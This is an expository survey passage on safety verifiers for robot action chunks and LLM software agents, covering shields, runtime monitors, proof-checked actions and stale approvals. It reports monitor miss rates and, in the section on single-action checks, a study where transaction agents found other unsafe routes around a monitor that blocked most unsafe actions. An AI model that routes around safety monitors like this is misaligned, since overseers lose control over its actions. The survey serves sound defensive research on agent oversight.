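The training labels come from a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward from each state. A chunk gets a good label if the predicted reward holds steady or rises while the chunk runs. If the robot collides or drops something, the label excludes any reward predicted after that point, and chunks that end within 20 steps before a failure also get lower labels. A chunk counts as valid if its score is no more than about 0.2 standard deviations below the average for its task, so a valid chunk may still be unsafe.

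If a chunk fails the check, the policy generates another, up to five in total. If all five fail, the robot executes the one with the highest estimated value. The first 20 steps of each run are not checked.

On a test set of about 100,000 chunks, the network passed 2.0 percent of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9 percent of the valid ones. These rates are of little use for predicting what happens when a source keeps proposing bad chunks. If all five candidates are invalid, the robot will execute one of them regardless of their scores.

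Sun and colleagues tested the system on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Over four groups of tasks, with 10,000 runs each, the average success rate rose from 30.8 to 37.6 percent. Picking one of five candidates at random made little difference, so the improvement came from the check, not the extra attempts. But the underlying policy was weak, since other policies complete more than 90 percent of the same tasks. The average decision time rose from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds, mostly because the policy had to generate more chunks.

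Pre-VLA resembles a post-shield that works on chunks, but it has no exact transition model from which to compute a safe set, and no reliable fallback when every candidate fails.

### Choosing how much of a chunk to execute

A verifier can also shorten a chunk, since one that starts well may end badly. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) estimates the chance that the policy can still finish its task after executing a given prefix of the chunk. One network predicts the policy's internal representation of the scene after each block of five actions. Another scores each predicted representation between 0 and 1, and the product of the scores is the estimate for the whole prefix.

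The training data show only whether each run succeeded, and a failed run may contain many good actions. Training raises the score of every block in a successful run. In a failed run, it lowers the product of the scores, and a small penalty on the sum of their shortfalls from 1 encourages the network to give low scores to only a few blocks. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same product as scores of 1 and 0.25, but their shortfalls add up to 1 instead of 0.75, so the penalty favours the pair with a single low score.

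Multiplying scores penalises long prefixes heavily, so the verifier raises the product for k blocks to the power 1/√k and extends the prefix until this adjusted score falls below 0.9. If every block scores 0.97, the plain product drops below 0.9 at the fourth block, but the adjusted score for all ten blocks is 0.908, so the robot executes all 50 actions. The plain product for those ten blocks is 0.74. A threshold of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90 percent chance of success, and Kim and colleagues do not present the adjusted score as a probability.

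The table shows results for one policy on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 runs each. AutoHorizon is an earlier method that chooses the length from the policy's attention patterns, without predicting the future.

| Actions executed per policy call | Success | Policy calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.15% | 38.1 |
| 10 | 87.45% | 19.2 |
| 30 | 72.55% | 7.8 |
| 50 | 56.80% | 5.4 |
| Chosen by AutoHorizon | 94.45% | 12.7 |
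| Chosen by the predictive verifier | 94.65% | 14.0 |

Adapting the length clearly helps. It is less clear whether predicting the future helps, because the verifier beat AutoHorizon by 4 runs out of 2,000, and AutoHorizon needed fewer calls. On 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, the verifier reached 58.6 percent, compared with 55.8 percent for the best fixed length.

The largest gain came on a real robot arm, which had to put a cube in a tray, stack two cubes and press a button. In 30 attempts at each task, the arm succeeded 74.4 percent of the time with the verifier and 41.1 percent with the best fixed length. The test did not include AutoHorizon.

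The threshold needs careful tuning. Success was 94.65 percent at a threshold of 0.90, but 85.65 percent at 0.89 and 89.45 percent at 0.91. A stricter threshold did not make the robot more reliable, perhaps because frequent new chunks interrupt its movements. The figure for 0.90 comes from the main evaluation and the others from a separate sweep, so differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

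The closest earlier method is the prefix acceptance of Zhou and colleagues, with only its value test kept. The hard check is gone because there is no exact transition model to simulate. There is also no trusted solver, because the policy that proposed the actions has to finish the task too. The verifier cannot reject a whole chunk, because the robot always executes at least the shortest prefix. For example, a cart 7 m from the wall would crash if it always had to execute one second of coasting, however low the score.

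### Checking while the chunk runs

Checks made in advance can't catch every slip, so *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares camera images with predictions while the robot carries out its action chunk. A learned model predicts the main features of the next few images from the latest image and the committed actions. A single mismatch may come from only a shadow or a brief contact, so another network computes a risk score based on mismatches that persist or grow. When the score crosses a threshold, the policy rewrites the rest of the chunk.

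The policy takes about three control steps, or 0.3 seconds, to produce a new plan, and the robot continues with the old plan while it waits. The new plan has to begin with the actions the robot carries out during that time, much as in the dynamic move blocking of Breschi and colleagues. How closely it follows the rest of the old plan depends on how far the score exceeded the threshold.

The threshold comes from conformal calibration on successful runs. It limits the chance that the monitor will interrupt a run that would have succeeded to 5 percent, and the measured rate was 4.8 percent. The guarantee covers only the first unnecessary intervention in a run, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. It doesn't bound the share of failures that the monitor misses, so a monitor that never intervened would also satisfy it. Liu and colleagues state this limit and add that the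 guarantee does not cover what happens after a repair.

Missed failures therefore have to be measured. In 12 simulated household tasks with added physical disturbances, the monitor gave a timely warning in 77.9 percent of cases and warned too late or not at all in the rest. A version that predicted from images alone, without the robot's actions, gave a timely warning in 48.6 percent. Knowing what the robot is trying to do evidently makes failures much easier to recognise.

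The full system completed 36.1 percent of runs on 50 tasks from RoboCasa365, a simulation of household chores. When the policy was called at regular intervals instead, with almost the same number of calls, it completed 27.6 percent. Only 3.9 points of the 8.5-point difference come from better timing, while 2.6 come from adjusting how much of the old plan to keep and 2.0 from a memory of completed subtasks. On multi-step tasks that the policy had not seen in training, the full system succeeded only 10.2 percent of the time.

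Liu and colleagues also tested whether the policy's own confidence could replace the monitor. In a quarter of ordinary runs, the policy was confident but the monitor reported a high risk, and these runs contained 48 percent of all failures. A confidence threshold of the kind used in selective prediction would have allowed these runs to proceed. Another 25 percent of failures happened in runs where neither signal gave a warning.

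CheckVLA is closest to event-triggered control, which is safe only if the stored plan keeps enough margin for the largest deviation that could occur before the next decision. Without an exact model, nobody can calculate that margin for a cup in a gripper. The fallback is also unreliable because the same policy that made the failing plan has to repair it. In a comparison from identical starting points, the repairs had a rescue rate of 16.9 percent and a harm rate of 2.8 percent.

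The delay in receiving a new plan also matters. A cart moving at 3 m/s needs 4.5 m to stop, so it can still stop if it is 5 m from the wall. If it coasts for 0.3 seconds while waiting for a new plan, it will be 4.1 m from the wall and unable to stop in time.

### Keeping an exact check for the parts that have a model

A robot's surroundings may be unpredictable, but its shape, joint limits and stopping distance are known. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use these in an ordinary shield that the learned components cannot override. A learned model estimates each candidate's progress and collision risk, but only to rank the candidates that the shield allows. If the shield allows none, the robot performs a braking manoeuvre verified in advance, then backs up, replans or asks a human for help if necessary.

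In 600 simulated runs, adding the learned ranking raised the success rate by 7 percentage points compared with the shield alone. The share of collisions that the system failed to predict fell from 21 to 14 percent. A 14 percent miss rate is tolerable in a ranking but would be unacceptable if the prediction were the only protection.

This design keeps the shield's guarantee for everything in the geometric model, provided that the model is conservative and the sensors identify free space correctly. However, the specification is incomplete. For example, the shield can stop the arm from hitting a shelf, but it has no rule about spilling the soup.

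### Checking a plan, an action or a record

Software agents run commands, edit files, fill in forms and make purchases. A computer can often check these actions exactly, for example by looking up whether a file exists, but it is hard to write down which actions are harmful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such checks and sorts them by whether the checks take place before, during or after execution.

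Suppose an agent has to replace a customer's flight and may not pay more than €300. It plans to cancel the old ticket and then buy a new one for €350. A check on the whole plan can reject it before the agent cancels anything. A check on each action allows the cancellation and then blocks the purchase, leaving the customer without a flight. The cart had the same problem when its verifier tested only for collisions. A check on the finished record detects the violation after the agent has paid, which is too late for this customer but may help improve the agent.

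A formal check of a whole plan requires a formal rule, which somebody has to translate from ordinary language. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models produced a translation with the right meaning only 25 to 34 percent of the time. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof shows only that the plan satisfies the mistranslated rule.

Checks on single actions are the most developed. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 percent. But blocking an action doesn't complete the task. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest rating for certainty because it rests on a single study. Unlike the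 cart, these agents had no fallback that could finish the task.

### Exact checks with incomplete rules

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies whether a lightweight program with no learned component can catch faulty actions. The program uses only the text of the action and the current state of the computer. The benchmark specifies each action's intended effect in advance and compares it with the actual effect. A trial can succeed, fail cleanly with the action refused, or fail silently, meaning that the action has the wrong effect and produces no error message.

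For terminal commands, the check tests whether the syntax is correct, whether the program exists and whether its help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and rejected 10.0 percent of the valid ones. It typically took 2.6 milliseconds.

Only the options test refused valid commands, because help texts are incomplete. The syntax and existence tests on their own caught half of the invalid commands. That result partly reflects the benchmark, which contains equal numbers of four kinds of error, two of which these tests always catch. The full check caught 91.6 percent of wrong options, so its overall score would be lower for an agent that mostly makes that mistake.

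Althoubi suggests that the exact tests should block a command, while the test of the options should only give a warning. If the check also ignores the most ambiguous kind of option, it warns about 7.0 percent of valid commands and catches as many errors as before.

This check works like a single-action shield whose specification is very incomplete. It detects a command that cannot run but accepts a well-formed command that deletes the wrong folder. It also assumes that the agent is careless rather than malicious.

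*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) adds rules about harm. The agent submits each action as a structured proposal with conditions that must hold before and after the action. For a deletion, the conditions could require that the file is in a temporary folder and that nothing outside that folder changes. A small trusted program carries out the action only after Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies that the proposal meets the conditions.

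In a test, this proof-based system blocked 67 percent of the unsafe file operations injected into a sandbox, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 percent. The system never blocked a harmless deletion, but it fell short of its target of blocking 95 percent of unsafe operations.

The remaining third of the unsafe actions met every written condition, so the proof checker was not at fault. Koomullil reports that the logs show which conditions to add, so the rules can improve over time, but they do not show whether the list is then complete. Of the earlier methods, this is most like a shield with a formal specification. Both lack a guarantee that the specification is complete, and proving the rules more rigorously cannot provide one.

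### Asking a model whether an action still makes sense

Some conditions are hard to write as rules, such as whether the right window is open before a program types into it. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turns recurring office tasks into reusable programs that click, type and edit files. Before each action that would change something, a model predicts from the screen whether the action should run now, yes or no. The system blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches 0.78, a threshold set on calibration examples.

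To test the check, the researchers ran correct programs from unexpected starting states, such as a closed document or a dialog box covering the window. This produced 24 actions that the check should have blocked.

| Model used for the check | Correct runs wrongly blocked | Wrong actions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | at most 8.4% | 17 of 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4–25.0% | 6 of 24 |

The more careful model still passed a quarter of the wrong actions. That figure comes from only 24 cases, so the true rate could be from about 10 to 47 percent. Each check took around 1.5 seconds, several hundred times as long as the check on terminal commands.

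This is selective prediction followed by deferral. It relies on a model's prediction about a screenshot rather than a complete specification. The threshold has no bound on wrong passes, and a bound calibrated on ordinary runs might not hold for unexpected starting states. The fallback's reliability depends on who takes over. A human may be able to resolve the problem, but the general-purpose agents in the same study completed only 56 or 74 percent of tasks on a standard benchmark, depending on the underlying model.

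### When an approval goes out of date

An approval applies to the state of the computer when the check runs. If the agent executes several approved actions in a row, a file, a web page or a permission may change before the last action runs. Engineers can leave a safety margin for a physical disturbance such as wind, but not for a change to a shared file, because another user may rewrite the whole file in an instant.

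Even a tiny change to a file can make an approved edit wrong. Suppose a verifier approves the edit "replace lines 40 to 52", and somebody then adds a line at the top of the file. The edit now overwrites the wrong lines, and the computer reports success. Althoubi measured such errors by applying 640 edits to 224 program files that had changed slightly since the edits were written. The table shows the results for single edits. In the remaining cases, the computer rejected the edit and left the file unchanged.

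| How the edit identifies its target | Applied correctly | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the old text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spaces | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

An edit that quotes the text it replaces is checked when it runs. If the text has changed, the edit fails cleanly and the agent can try again. Accepting the closest match lets many more edits go through but can change the wrong place, and when one edit changed several places in a file, the share of silent errors rose from 2.3 to 39 percent. A stricter version accepts an approximate match only if it is very similar to the quoted text and clearly better than the next best match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only about half of the single edits to changed files.

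Refusing an edit is a reliable fallback because a file doesn't keep changing when the agent stops. Restoring a backup is less reliable because somebody first has to notice the error.

Permissions can change too. Suppose a verifier allows an agent to copy a salary report into a private folder, and a colleague opens the folder to the whole company before the copying starts. The command is still well formed and the file still exists, but copying the report would now let the whole company read it. Checking who can read the folder just before copying would catch this. Even then, the permissions could change between the check and the copying unless the storage system performs both as a single operation. Many systems do something similar for file edits, saving a new version only if nobody has changed the old one in the meantime.

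Checking again before every action solves only part of the problem, because the new check may block an action halfway through a plan. In the flight example, suppose the new ticket costs €280 when the verifier approves the plan, and the price rises to €350 after the agent has cancelled the old one. Blocking the purchase keeps spending within the limit but leaves the customer without a ticket. The agent should buy the new ticket first and then cancel the old one. If the price rises, the customer still has the old ticket, and if the cancellation fails, the customer has two. A verifier that checks whole plans can enforce this order by requiring that the agent be able to stop after any action without serious harm. This is the recoverability test from the cart example, and a person must decide which half-finished states are acceptable.
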